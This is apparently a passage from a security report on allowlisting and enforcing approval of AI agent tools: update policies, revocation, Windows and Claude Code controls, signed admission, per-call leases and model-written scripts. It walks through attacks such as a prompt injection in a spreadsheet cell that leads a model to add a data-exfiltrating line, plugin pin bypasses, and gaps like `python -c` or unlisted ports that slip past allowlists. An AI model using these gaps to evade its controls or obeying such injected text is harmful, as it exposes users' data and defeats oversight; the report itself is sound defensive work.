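Approving each version protects against a publisher that turns malicious, a thief who steals the publisher's key and a mistake in an update, but it takes a lot of work. If the company uses 200 tools, each with two updates a month, and each review takes half an hour, the reviews would take 200 hours a month, more than one full-time employee can work. Reviewers under this pressure may start to approve updates without reading them, and the reviews would then delay updates without providing much protection.

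Trusting the publisher automatically avoids the delay and the work, but the company then depends on everyone who can use the publisher's key. This may be reasonable for a large supplier whose software already runs throughout the company. It is much riskier for an unknown publisher whose first release is the only one anybody has checked, as the cloned skills on skills.sh showed.

The company could also review only the differences between versions. If a tool's capabilities were *A*(*old*) before the update and *A*(*new*) after it, a person would look first at

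*A*(*new*) \ *A*(*old*)

An update that starts sending data over the network adds to this set, while one that corrects a spelling mistake does not. Wu and colleagues mention tracking such changes as a possible use of their method. The comparison would miss an update that only changes the address the data is sent to, so reviewers should compare the addresses too.

Another option is to wait, perhaps a week, before accepting any new release, in the hope that someone else will discover a problem first. This takes little effort and would stop attacks that people notice within days. It wouldn't have stopped TrojanPony, whose skills were available for about five months before AIR's report. The delay also doesn't protect against a web page that changes after the week ends. And if everyone waits, fewer people try the new version, so problems may take longer to surface.

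Delaying an update that fixes a security flaw leaves the company exposed, especially if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. The company therefore needs a way to approve urgent fixes quickly. It can't exempt every release labeled a security fix from review, because an attacker with a stolen signing key could use the same label. A person should read the changes and, if possible, confirm the flaw from another source. Disabling the tool until the review is finished may be safer than running the old version or the new one.

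Approval can also have levels. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes four for a skill: unverified, declared, tested and formal. At the declared level, a trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that it stays within its stated capabilities. The formal level, which the paper describes as an aspiration, requires a proof that software can check. Each signer may vouch only up to a certain level. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) adds that every new skill starts as unverified and that, while it is unverified, a person must approve each action the agent can't undo. A company could put new versions of an approved tool at this lowest level during the waiting period. Employees would get the update sooner but would have to answer more prompts.

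Whichever policy a company chooses, a pin protects the company only if the client enforces it correctly. AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* describes a flaw that let plugins bypass pins in four major coding agents.

### Withdrawing approval

Suppose Larkfield finds that invoice-reader 1.3 has a bug that exposes customers' invoices. Nobody has stolen Larkfield's signing key, and its other releases are fine. The company that approved the tool should revoke only version 1.3, so that employees can go back to 1.2 or move to a corrected 1.4. It should also block 1.3 by its hash, because Larkfield's signature on it is still valid and an attacker who knows about the bug might try to get it installed again.

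If somebody steals Larkfield's key, the company must stop trusting the key itself, because the thief can sign another release within minutes of one being revoked. This can also block every good release that Larkfield signed with the key. If the company has kept the hashes of the versions it reviewed, it can continue to allow those while Larkfield signs them again with a new key. A company that trusted only the signature may be unable to tell Larkfield's releases from the thief's without reliable timestamps.

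Brand-landingpage is a harder case because AIR changed neither the key nor the release. A company could block the website, but the attacker might move the page to another site and update the skill, so it is safer to revoke the skill as well. The company should also look for other approved tools that link to the same website.

Removing a skill from a registry stops new installations but leaves existing copies in place. Vercel and Microsoft removed the clones that Zenity reported, but people who had installed them still had to delete them by hand. Registries can also be slow to act. When Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* came out, at least eight skills that Snyk had confirmed as malicious were still available on ClawHub. A company therefore needs its own record of where each tool is installed so that it can find every copy. After removing a malicious tool, it should replace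 any password or access key that the tool could have read, since these may already have been stolen.

VirusTotal (2026) offers an add-on that checks files for agents and lets work continue if its service is unavailable. Its strict setting blocks only files whose exact hashes VirusTotal has already flagged. The add-on is a useful addition to an allowlist, but like any blocklist, it misses new malware.

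### Who should approve

The platform's owner, the employer whose data is at risk, or a registry that many companies share could control the list.

A platform owner, such as the maker of a popular agent, is in the best position to act quickly. It sees tools from many publishers, so it can link a malicious plugin to others from the same account, and it can withdraw a plugin from all its customers at once. Apple uses notarization in this way. The owner can also afford specialists that most employers cannot.

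But the owner may sell tools that compete with the ones it reviews. An agent maker with its own invoice tool could delay or reject Larkfield's and cite security as the reason. Larkfield would have trouble proving otherwise, because reviewers can't publish every detail of their checks without helping attackers. Technical requirements can also place a heavy burden on developers, even when a platform applies them fairly. When Anthropic stopped accepting MCP bundles in its directory, developers who wanted a listing had to offer their tools in another form. A small developer may also face a separate review for every agent it supports, each with its own forms and test cases.

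Apple limits this problem somewhat by notarizing apps without judging whether they are useful. An agent platform could do the same and judge quality only in a list of recommendations. NVIDIA's live test suits a catalog of its own skills, but a dominant platform that required such a test for every outside tool would gain a lot of influence over which products succeed.

An employer has less reason to favor one supplier and knows more about its own risks. It might allow a tool for public documents but forbid it for payroll. However, if all reviews were left to employers, they would repeat one another's work, and many have nobody qualified to do it. Those employers may approve only well-known suppliers, which would hurt a small developer like Larkfield even if its tool is safe. If each customer also sends its own security questionnaire, answering them could take Larkfield more time than writing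 the software.

Employers also need to know what their staff are installing. Yang and colleagues found that skills reach a company through public marketplaces, open-source projects that developers copy, and sharing between colleagues. These skills rarely go through the checks that a company applies to other software. An approval process that covers only marketplaces would miss the other two routes.

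A shared registry can spread the cost of review. Larkfield would submit its tool once, and hundreds of employers could use the results. Registries can also be very cheap for small developers, as ClawHub was, but ClawHub's low requirements made it easy for attackers to use too. An operator who wants a registry to grow has a reason to keep its requirements low. Popularity is a poor substitute for review, since AIR's skill benefited from stars that people had given to other skills in the same repository. A registry's operator may not be neutral either. Vercel, which owns skills.sh, sells services to software developers, some of whose products may compete with its own.

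Dividing the work among registries, platforms and employers seems better than giving any one of them complete control. A registry or platform could scan each release for malware, publish the results and sign a statement that names the exact version it checked. Employers could then decide which tools to allow for which data, without repeating the scan. They should also be able to add tools that the platform has rejected or never reviewed, as Apple lets organizations do on Macs they manage. This would make it harder for a platform to shut out a competitor, although most small customers would probably keep the platform's default list.

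A common checklist would make such results easier to share. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, released version 1.0 of its Agentic Skills Top 10 on August 17, 2026, according to Adversa AI, a security company that helped review it. If reviewers reported their findings under the list's ten headings, Larkfield could give the same report to several customers.

Developers also need a way to challenge a mistake. In the imaginary marketplace, the scanner wrongly flagged about 1,730 plugins. A large publisher can call someone at the platform, but a developer working alone may lose most of a product's sales while waiting for an answer. Wu and colleagues recommend that anyone who deploys their detector offer an appeal. A useful appeal would need a deadline for the decision and a reviewer who can read the evidence. If the platform sells a competing tool, the reviewer should come from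 outside the platform.

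## Enforcing the list at installation, loading and each call

An allowlist works only if a program checks each tool against it and blocks those that don't match. An agent's client can check a tool when somebody installs it, when the client loads it at the start of a session, or before each call. Suppose a company has approved version 1.2 of invoice-reader, a local MCP server from Larkfield.

A check at installation adds little delay because it happens once, while the employee is already waiting for the download. But nothing checks the files again after that. Another program could rewrite them the next day, and if the company revoked version 1.2 a week later, the installed copy would keep running. Employees can also bypass the check by copying a server's folder from a colleague and adding a line to the client's settings file.

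If the client hashes the files again whenever it starts the server, it will detect the rewritten file, and it can check for revocations at the same time. macOS does something similar when a user opens an app. However, an agent's session can last for days, during which a server can change its tool descriptions and a remote server's owner can replace all of its code. Loading a server also gives the model all of its tools, so if one reads invoices and another deletes them, the model gets both.

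Before a call, the client knows which tool the model has chosen and the inputs for it, and can consult an up-to-date revocation list. This check adds a little time to every call. It also can't be the only check, because a local server starts running as soon as the client launches it, and a malicious one can copy files before the model calls a tool.

### A pin that nobody compared with the download

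A marketplace pins a plugin by recording the exact version that its reviewers approved, and the client should install only that version. In September 2026 AIR Security disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw in how four coding agents installed pinned plugins. The agents requested the pinned version but did not check that they had received it. Anyone who controlled the plugin's repository could substitute different code, and the client would still report that the pinned version had installed successfully.

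The attack required no click from the victim and could work even if the marketplace's operators were honest. GitHub's reference for Copilot describes a pinned installation as unaffected by later changes to a repository's branches, so a careful company had good reason to rely on the pin.

AIR Security found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. By late September the position was as follows:

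| Coding agent | Status | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Fixed in version 2.1.179 | Released on June 16; the release notes do not mention the fix |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | The public list of changes includes the new check |
| GitHub Copilot (Microsoft) | No fix reported | No published change adds the check |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | No fix planned | Google is retiring the program for most users |

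The repair is short. After the download, the client works out the hash of what is actually on the disk. If *m′* is the copy that arrived, the client continues only if

*H*(*m′*) = pin

A pin protects the user only if the client makes this comparison. If the client doesn't, a marketplace can't fully make up for it, because the client decides what to install. AIR Security sells a competing marketplace and says its own customers were safe, but OpenAI's public change to Codex supports AIR's account of the flaw.

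Because Anthropic said nothing about its fix, a company that reads release notes to decide which updates are urgent would have seen no reason to hurry. By September 18, the flaw still had no number in the CVE catalog, the public list that many companies use to track what they need to patch.

### The Windows registry

The Windows on-device agent registry is the closest working counterpart to Gatekeeper for agent tools. It lists the MCP servers that agents on a Windows machine can find and use. Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (May 2025) announced the registry with five requirements for servers, and Microsoft's later announcement and documentation show what happened to each requirement.

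| Requirement in May 2025 | Treatment in the preview |
|---|---|
| The publisher signs the code, so that Microsoft can trace and revoke it | The default policy shows only signed servers |
| The server cannot change its tool definitions while running | The package's manifest must contain a fixed tool list |
| The server has a package identity, which ties it to a Windows app package | Required by default |
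| The server declares the privileges it needs | The package must name the user folders it wants to open |
| Somebody tests the server's exposed interfaces for security flaws | Not among the published conditions for running a server in containment |

The fixed tool list is meant to prevent rug pulls, in which a server changes a tool's description after approval. Apple needed no such rule because a Mac app's description does not affect what the app does.

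Windows also puts a proxy, a program that relays messages, between each client and the servers it uses. The proxy can apply policies, prompt the user for consent and record what the agent did. In the original plan, the user would approve each combination of client and tool. The Windows design can therefore control individual calls, whereas Gatekeeper checks an app when it opens.

Once approved, a server runs in its own Windows session under a separate agent account. Microsoft says the server has no direct access to the user's files, credentials, settings or open apps. It can still use the internet and run programs within its own account. If invoice-reader turned out to be malicious, it could not directly read the employee's saved passwords the way an ordinary program might.

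This protection has a large gap. A server that needs the Documents folder can request access, but Windows grants the permission to the client, not the server. Once an employee lets invoice-reader open Documents, every other server that the same client uses can open it too, including the least trustworthy one.

Servers packaged as MCP bundles cannot run in the contained agent session, and Microsoft keeps them out of the registry unless the user turns on a setting called "Reduce protections for agent connectors". This is more like Gatekeeper's "Anywhere" option than its "Open Anyway" button, because it applies to every such server and not only the one the user wants. Microsoft intends the setting for testing. But during the preview, a developer whose server has to work inside the user's own session, perhaps to control an open app, must ship it without a package. Anyone who wants that server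 through the registry then has to turn the setting on.

Microsoft introduced these controls gradually and warned that its first private preview might not enforce all of them. In November 2025, it put the registry's servers into preview with two policies (*Preparing for what's next*, 2025). The default admits only servers that are properly packaged and signed, declare their capabilities and can run in containment. The other lets developers bypass these checks on machines in developer mode. Microsoft also previewed controls that let administrators choose between the policies for groups of machines.

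In June 2026, Microsoft's documentation still labeled the feature as pre-release, although containment was already the default for packaged servers. In October, *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported that Microsoft had made its execution containers for agents generally available and that management policies would follow. The containers are a separate feature, so their release does not show that the registry has left preview.

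Microsoft says all these protections apply to servers that a client reaches through the registry. They would presumably not apply to a server that a client starts from its own settings file, much as the notarization requirement does not apply to a Mac program without a quarantine mark. The registry can also include remote servers, but Windows cannot confine code that runs on another machine.

### Lists that match names, commands and addresses

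Anthropic offers companies several allowlists for its own clients. Its documentation does not describe a signature or a hash in any of their entries.

| Control | What it matches | If the company sets no list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's list of MCP servers | A web address, the command that starts the server, or a name | Every server loads unless a blocklist forbids it |
| Claude Code's list of plugin marketplaces | The source that plugins come from | The company sets no limit, but an app that launches Claude Code can supply a list |
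| Claude Desktop's extension allowlist | Extensions that an owner picks from the directory or uploads | Users can install any extension in the directory |

None of these controls blocks unlisted tools until an administrator configures it to. Anthropic says that, by default, anyone running Claude Code can connect any MCP server. It reviews the connectors in its directory against listing criteria but does not audit the security of any MCP server.

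An administrator can take complete control by installing a file called managed-mcp.json on each machine. Claude Code then loads the servers defined in that file and refuses any that employees or their plugins try to add. An empty file turns off nearly all MCP servers. Separate settings let the administrator restore a few, such as connectors from employees' Claude accounts.

The more flexible option is a list of permitted servers that employees may add themselves. Claude Code evaluates each server in this order:

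1. It combines the allowlists and blocklists from all the settings that apply.
2. It refuses any server that matches a blocklist entry.
3. If an allowlist exists, it refuses any server that fails to match it.

Step 1 is easy to get wrong. Unless the administrator also turns on the `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` setting, Claude Code adds the entries in an employee's own settings file to the company's allowlist, so the employee can approve anything. Turning it on without supplying a list doesn't help either, because step 3 then has nothing to enforce.

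Anthropic warns that a name entry "is not a security control", because employees choose the names when they add servers. But once the list contains any web address, every remote server must match a listed address, and a matching name is not enough. Likewise, once the list contains any command, every local server must match a listed command.

A command must match its allowlist entry exactly, including every argument in order, but the entry doesn't cover environment variables, the named settings that a program reads when it starts. Some of these variables can make Node.js load additional code, so an approved command can run code that nobody approved. An administrator can prevent this by defining the server in managed-mcp.json with the variables already set. A command such as `npx -y server` can download a package by name and run it, so an entry for that command approves whatever the package's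 owner has published most recently.

Address entries can also be narrower than they look. A blocklist entry for `https://staging.example.com/*` covers only the standard HTTPS port, so it would not block a server on port 8443 at the same host.

Claude Code makes these checks when it loads a server and again when a user reconnects one. An employee whose server disappears may get no explanation, so Anthropic advises administrators to announce new restrictions. Changes can also take time to reach an agent already running. If an administrator removes a server supplied through the company's central settings, an interactive session disconnects from it after reading the new settings, but an unattended run keeps it until the run ends.

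Claude Code has separate lists of permitted and blocked plugin marketplaces. Anthropic also applies the lists from its administration console when somebody uses its website to add a marketplace from a Git repository. The lists control only where plugins come from, so a trusted marketplace can still deliver a harmful plugin.

Claude Desktop enforces its allowlist at installation. Anthropic's *Enabling and using the desktop extension allowlist* explains that the allowlist is off by default and available to owners of Team and Enterprise plans. When an owner turns it on, the app deletes every extension employees have already installed and blocks all extensions until the owner adds some back. Employees can no longer install a bundle by dragging it into the app. This is a sensible way to start, since existing extensions may be unsafe. But Anthropic acknowledges that the allowlist does not protect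 against changes to an extension's files after installation. The client could detect such changes by comparing the files with signed hashes each time it loaded the extension.

### Admitting a server and permitting its tools

None of these lists by itself separates approving a server from approving its tools. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) treats these as two decisions. Metere's company, Enclawed, makes a security-hardened agent and wanted it to use Google's Gmail server. Connecting in the usual way would have given the model every tool on that server, including any that could delete mail.

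In Metere's design, a server publishes a short signed document at a fixed web address. The document gives the server's identity, publisher, version and clearance. The clearance is the most sensitive level of data the server may handle. Each level has a rank, which by default is 0 for public data, 1 for internal, 2 for confidential and 3 for restricted.

The client has its own list of trusted signing keys and, for each key, the levels that its owner may vouch for. In the strict edition of Enclawed, the client locks this list at startup, so an attacker who gains influence over the agent later can't add a key. Before using a server, the client works through these steps and refuses the server at the first failure:

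1. Download the document.
2. Confirm that it is well formed and describes an MCP server.
3. Confirm that it has a signature and identifies the signing key.
4. Find that key on the list of trusted keys.
5. Check that the key has not expired.
6. Check that the key's owner may vouch for the clearance in the document.
7. Verify the signature.
8. Check that the clearance is high enough for the task.
9. If the document lists the hosts where it is valid, check that the server is at one of them.

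Suppose Larkfield's server claims clearance for confidential data and the company needs it to handle internal data. Write *s* for the server's level and *r* for the level the task requires. Step 8 succeeds because

rank(*s*) = 2 ≥ rank(*r*) = 1

Step 6 stops a signer that the company trusts only with public data from vouching for a payroll server. Step 9 stops an attacker from copying Larkfield's genuine document onto another server, but only if Larkfield included the list of hosts.

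Passing all nine steps admits the server but permits none of its tools. For each server *S*, the company also writes a closed list of tools, *A*(*S*). The client allows a call to tool *t* only if

*S* is admitted and *t* ∈ *A*(*S*)

If a prompt injection causes the model to call a tool named `delete_everything`, the client blocks the call before sending anything to Google, even if the server advertises that tool. The client also repeats the server check on each call, so a server that has connected successfully can still be rejected later.

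Metere tested this with a language model playing the attacker. The model produced 27,025 different tool names that resembled permitted ones, for instance by swapping in look-alike letters, and 14,378 forged documents. The client refused them all. The number of refusals is not very informative, because the client accepts only an exact match and the model had no signing key, so almost any number of attempts should fail. A smaller set of handwritten attacks was more informative because it exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which accepted a genuine document from the wrong host. Metere fixed the flaw.

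The document contains no hash of the server's code or its tool definitions. If a permitted tool called `create_draft` began to send messages, its name would still be on the list and the signature would still be valid. Metere leaves such changes to a separate monitoring program. The only way to revoke a single document before its signing key expires is to remove the key. The proposed standard also has a minor contradiction, since its rules require clients to ignore unknown fields but its formal schema rejects any document that has one.

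Enclawed sells a strict edition of the agent, which refuses servers that fail the check, and distributes an open edition, which only warns about them. Google publishes no document of this kind for its Gmail server, so Enclawed ships its own signed file that registers Google's address and the permitted tools. In the case that prompted the design, protection therefore depends on the tool list and on Enclawed vouching for the server. Any company could sign such a file today for a server whose publisher signs nothing.

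### A certificate for the whole set of tools

An allowlist can permit a dangerous combination of tools if each tool is approved separately. An agent that reads payroll files is safer if it has no way to send data out. If somebody later adds an approved web browser, each tool passes its own check, even though nobody considered that the agent could now send payroll data out.

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, addresses this by issuing a certificate to the agent for its complete set of tools. In simplified form, the certificate contains

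*K* = SHA-256(*C*(every tool's name, version, code hash and permissions))

where *C* again converts the information to one standard form. When the agent asks for something sensitive, such as the password to the payroll system, a verifier

1. checks the chain of certificates back to a trusted person or organization;
2. computes *K* from the agent's current tools and compares it with the value in the certificate;
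3. checks that the certificate permits access to something this sensitive;
4. checks that nobody has revoked the certificate.

Adding the browser changes *K*, so the agent loses access until somebody approves the new combination. Ordinary conversation does not affect *K*.

The basic check takes 97 microseconds. A version that hides the agent's full tool list from other organizations takes 13.8 milliseconds. In trials with groups of 5 to 20 agents that called real language models, Zhou measured a total overhead of less than 0.02%, because the models take much longer than the checks.

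People's time is likely to be the larger burden, because every update to a tool would invalidate the certificate of any agent that has it. Grouping updates into a weekly release would help but would delay fixes. For closed-source tools, Zhou hashes the public description instead of the code, so changing the code without changing the description leaves *K* unchanged. The verifier also needs an accurate list of the agent's tools, so the agent must not be able to alter the program that reports them.

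### Permission for a single call

A remote server can pass a check when the client connects and then change before the next call. *ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with permission to update one support ticket. The agent picks the right tool, but before its request arrives, the operator rolls the server back to an older version with a known security flaw. The agent's login is still valid, so the old version handles the request.

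Their solution is an attested lease, a signed permission that expires quickly and covers one narrowly defined action. It works as follows:

1. The client describes the call it wants to make, including the tool, the object and the permitted range of inputs.
2. A verifier examines evidence about the software that is running on the server and signs a time-stamped result.
3. An issuer combines this result with the user's login and the description of the call to produce the lease. The lease also names the client's key, so a thief who copies the lease can't use it.
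4. A gate on the server's side checks the lease immediately before the tool runs. It refuses if the software is not the software that the verifier examined, if the result is too old, or if the call goes beyond the description.

Low-risk calls can skip the lease, so a company might require one for payments and not for reading public documents.

Ding and colleagues compared five arrangements on six types of misuse, such as calling the wrong tool or reusing a permission for a later step. Ninety-five percent of ordinary calls took no longer than the times below.

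| Arrangement | Types of misuse blocked (of 6) | Time per call |
|---|---|---|
| Login only | 0 | 12.20 ms |
| Login, with a software check at connection | 0 | 17.30 ms |
| Rules about tools, inputs and order of calls | 5 | 11.06 ms |
| Short-lived permission without a software check | 4 | 11.57 ms |
| Attested lease | 6 | 15.34 ms |

The lease added 3.14 milliseconds (25.7%) to the login check. A person would not notice this beside the seconds a model often takes to respond. Differences of a millisecond are probably noise, because the test used only 40 ordinary calls for each of the two arrangements, and the setups in the two rows that were faster than the login check do more work than it does. The verifier was also simulated, and checking real security hardware could take longer.

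Rules about calls blocked five of the six attack types without checking the server's software. In another test, the complete design blocked all 190 attacks. Without the software check, 30 got through, all involving compromised or substituted software.

The gate's success depended heavily on how recent the verifier's result was. When the gate accepted results up to 50 milliseconds old, it caught every case in which the server changed between the check and the call. With a limit of half a second it caught 60%, and with a limit of five seconds it caught none. These percentages depend on the delays the researchers chose, but the pattern explains why checking at connection did so badly, since the server's software can change in the hours between connection and a call.

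The design assumes that every request must pass through the gate, which the server's operator or hosting platform controls. The gate could therefore protect customers if an intruder altered Larkfield's software or an engineer deployed the wrong version. But a dishonest Larkfield that controlled the gate could route requests around it.

### Six calls

Suppose a company's client combines a signature check, a list of servers, a pin for each server, a revocation list and a closed list of tools for each server. An agent asks to make one call to each of the six local servers below.

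| Tool requested | State of its server | What the client finds | Earliest point to catch it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `convert_currency` | Unsigned | No signature to verify | Installation | Refuse |
| `book_travel` | Signed but unlisted | A valid signature, but no entry on the list | Installation | Refuse, and let the employee request a review |
| `read_totals` | Listed | Signature, pin and tool all match | No problem to catch | Allow |
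| `read_contract` | Listed but changed since approval | The files' hash differs from the pin | Loading | Refuse and report the change |
| `scan_receipt` | Revoked | The signature and pin match, but the version is on the revocation list | Loading, or the next call if the revocation comes later | Refuse and stop the server |
| `delete_invoices` | Listed, but this tool is not | The server passes, but its tool list lacks this name | The call | Refuse the call and leave the server running |

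If the client had checked only at installation, it would have refused `convert_currency` and `book_travel` and let the other four calls through. Checking again at loading would also have caught the changed files and any revocation made before the session began. Only a check on individual tools would have caught `delete_invoices`. The client could also leave unapproved tools out of the list it shows the model, so the model doesn't propose calls that will fail. It should still check each call in case the model produces an unapproved tool's name anyway.

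A list that matches only commands would allow `read_contract`, and also the unsigned currency converter if somebody had listed its command.

If `read_contract` were on a remote server, the client would need something like an attested lease to detect the changed code.

The client also needs a rule for when it can't finish a check, perhaps because the revocation list is offline. If it refuses every call, a network fault stops all the company's agents. If it allows every call, an attacker who can block the connection can keep a revoked tool in use. Metere's strict edition refuses, as does Ding and colleagues' gate. A reasonable compromise would be to let tools that only read public data keep running for an hour using the last revocation list the client received, and to refuse anything that spends money, deletes files or sends data outside the company.

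## Code that the model writes during a task

An employee asks an agent to total the unpaid invoices in a spreadsheet and post the result in the finance team's chat channel. No approved tool does this, so the model writes a 40-line Python script, summary.py, that opens invoices.xlsx, adds up the totals and posts a short message. The client saves the script and runs it a second later.

Nobody could have put a script that the model writes during a task on an allowlist in advance. The script has no outside publisher whose signature the client could verify, and nobody has read it.

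The script may do what the employee wanted. But suppose a supplier has typed an instruction into a cell of the spreadsheet, and the model reads it while working out the sheet's layout. This prompt injection leads the model to add one line that uploads the whole file to the supplier's server. The harmful script and the harmless one come from the same model and client, in response to the same request.

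### How an approved interpreter runs unapproved code

Python is an interpreter, a program that reads instructions as text and carries them out. Command shells such as bash are interpreters too. On a computer that checks signatures only when a program starts, summary.py runs as follows:

1. The client asks the operating system to start Python and passes along the file name summary.py.
2. The operating system verifies Python's signature, finds Python on the allowlist and starts it.
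3. Python opens summary.py. To the operating system, this looks the same as opening a spreadsheet.
4. Python carries out the 40 lines with the employee's permissions.

The signature check worked correctly, but it covered only the Python interpreter, not the script it ran. An allowlist entry for Python therefore permits any Python code. The code doesn't have to be in a file, because `python -c` runs whatever text follows it. Gatekeeper's rule for apps has the same limit.

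### Extending the check to scripts

NetBSD, a free Unix-like operating system, tries to close this gap in its kernel, the core of the system. Its Veriexec feature keeps a list of files with their hashes and how each may be run. NetBSD's *veriexec(5)* (2011) distinguishes direct execution, in which a user starts a program, from indirect execution, in which the kernel starts an interpreter because a script's first line names it. An administrator can list Python for indirect use only. Employees can then run a listed script by name, but `python summary.py` fails because it starts Python directly, and running summary.py by name fails because the script is not on the list.

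According to NetBSD's *veriexec(8)*, Veriexec enforces these rules only at the two highest of its four strict levels. The list can change only at the lowest level, where Veriexec enforces nothing, so an agent could not add its new script while the protection is on. The highest level forbids creating new files, which suits a machine that does one fixed job but would leave a coding agent able to do almost nothing.

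Windows is less strict with PowerShell, Microsoft's command shell and scripting language. A company can turn on App Control for Business, a Windows feature that restricts which software may run. PowerShell then checks each script with Windows before running it. Microsoft's *How App Control works with PowerShell* lists three possible outcomes: the script is allowed, blocked, or run in Constrained Language Mode. A script in this mode cannot define classes, load arbitrary .NET code (.NET is Microsoft's programming platform) or use most .NET objects. The same limits apply to typed commands. A generated script could still do simple work, and none of the listed restrictions specifically covers sending data over a network.

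PowerShell itself enforces the policy's decision on a script, so the protection works only with interpreters that do the same. Microsoft's *Script enforcement with Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC)* (2024), which uses the older name for App Control for Business, warns that many Python engines do not. A company that allows one of these engines implicitly allows every script the engine runs. Microsoft may have narrowed this gap since then. In *App Control for Business*, Poulsen (2026) announced a session on a new model for enforcing rules on scripts.

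Linux has a newer check that any interpreter can use. Mickaël Salaün's change to the kernel, *exec* (2024), lets an interpreter ask whether the kernel would allow a particular file to execute, without executing it. `python summary.py` can then get the same answer as running summary.py directly. Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* describes two settings that determine what the interpreter should do:

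| Check files | Deny typed commands | A script in a file | Code typed in or passed with `-c` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Runs | Runs |
| On | Off | Runs only if the kernel would allow it | Runs |
| Off | On | Runs | Refused |
| On | On | Runs only if the kernel would allow it | Refused |

Both settings are off by default. With only the file check on, an agent could get around it by passing the same 40 lines with `-c`. If the agent can mark its own files as executable, summary.py may pass the check anyway, so the administrator also needs a rule that prevents anyone from executing files stored where the agent can write. Neither setting affects an interpreter whose developers have not added the check.

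All three systems can separate reviewed scripts from unreviewed ones. Since generated code is always unreviewed, they can only block it, restrict it or let it through.

### Signatures that name nobody

Agents also write programs in languages such as C, which a compiler turns into machine code. Macs with Apple processors require this code to have at least an ad hoc signature, which names no developer. Apple's *macOS Big Sur 11.0.1 Universal Apps Release Notes* explain that Apple's development tools add one automatically when they build a program, so the code is signed even though nobody has approved it. In *Automatic code signing*, a thread on the Apple Developer Forums, a developer who had signed nothing was puzzled to find a signature on a copy of Python. The Mac reported it as "adhoc,linker-signed", meaning that the linker, the tool that assembles the finished program, had added it.

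In simplified form, the two kinds of signature contain

Developer ID: cdhash, Sign(*sk*, cdhash)

Ad hoc: cdhash

where the cdhash is the single value that stands for the program's exact contents and *sk* is the developer's private key. An ad hoc signature involves no key, so anyone who changes the program can compute a new cdhash and sign the result again. The CrashStealer malware did this to its own copies. The signature can reveal that a file is damaged or that somebody altered it carelessly, but a competent attacker can replace it.

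Apple says that programs signed this way cannot pass Gatekeeper. But a program compiled on the same Mac normally has no quarantine mark, so the agent's program runs anyway. A rule for agents that only required code to be signed would therefore admit everything the agent compiles, so the rule also has to restrict whose signatures are accepted.

### Five ways to handle the script

A company could refuse all generated code, ask a person to approve it each time, let the client sign it automatically, run it only in a sandbox, or let it act only through approved tools. The table shows what happens to both versions of summary.py under each policy.

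| Policy | Honest script | Script that also uploads the file |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse all generated code | Does not run, so the employee gets no summary | Does not run |
| Ask a person each time | Runs after a click | Probably runs after a click |
| Sign it automatically | Runs | Runs, with an equally valid signature |
| Run it only in a sandbox | Runs if the sandbox allows the spreadsheet and the chat service | The upload fails |
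| Let it call only approved tools | Runs if there are tools to read the sheet and post a message | The upload fails |

### Refusing generated code

Refusing to run the code gives the strongest protection and needs no judgment about what the code does. MITRE's *Execution Prevention*, part of a widely used catalog of attack methods and defenses, advises blocking Python where people do not need it. An agent that only looks up invoices could work under this rule, but a coding agent could not test its code. Our employee would have to total the invoices by hand or wait for somebody to build and approve a tool.

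Refusal is also hard to enforce completely, because so many ordinary programs can run code. Anthropic's list of permission rules that let Claude Code run anything included rules for shells, Python, JavaScript and Ruby interpreters, and package managers' run commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that any such list will be incomplete.

### Asking a person each time

Asking a person to approve the code keeps the agent useful and puts that person in charge of each decision. But an approval shows only that the person clicked, and there is good evidence that people often click without reading.

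Anthropic initially found that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported a figure of 97%. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time, with the rejection rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

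These testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real employee would. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was announcing an automated replacement for the prompts. But the testers got worse as a session went on, and fatigue or habit seems a more likely explanation for that than low stakes.

An independent survey supports this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how they supervise coding agents. Sixty-four percent said they often approved at least one of seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files, without close review. The share was 61% even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents produced. A developer might therefore review every line of code that goes into a product but approve a temporary script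 like summary.py without close review, even though it can do harm as soon as it runs.

Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% reported often approving something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. People who use agents heavily may both hear about more problems and approve more requests, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long each person had used agents. The sample does not represent developers in general.

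Part of the trouble is that a request to run `python summary.py` looks the same whether or not the script contains the extra upload. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports having both problems. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line.

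A better prompt would list the files the script reads and the addresses it contacts, and let the employee open the code. In the 2026 survey, developers who inspected diffs, which show changes line by line, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people pay more attention to fewer, more meaningful questions, although the comparison isn't exact because plans are easier to disagree with.

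The client should also compare hashes just before running the script, as it would for a pinned plugin, in case the agent or another program has changed the file since the employee approved it.

Many users avoid the prompts by writing rules that allow certain shell commands without asking. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line program had written such a rule. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules such as `python:*`, which let an interpreter run anything. These rules recreate the interpreter problem inside the client, because an employee who has one will never see a prompt for summary.py.

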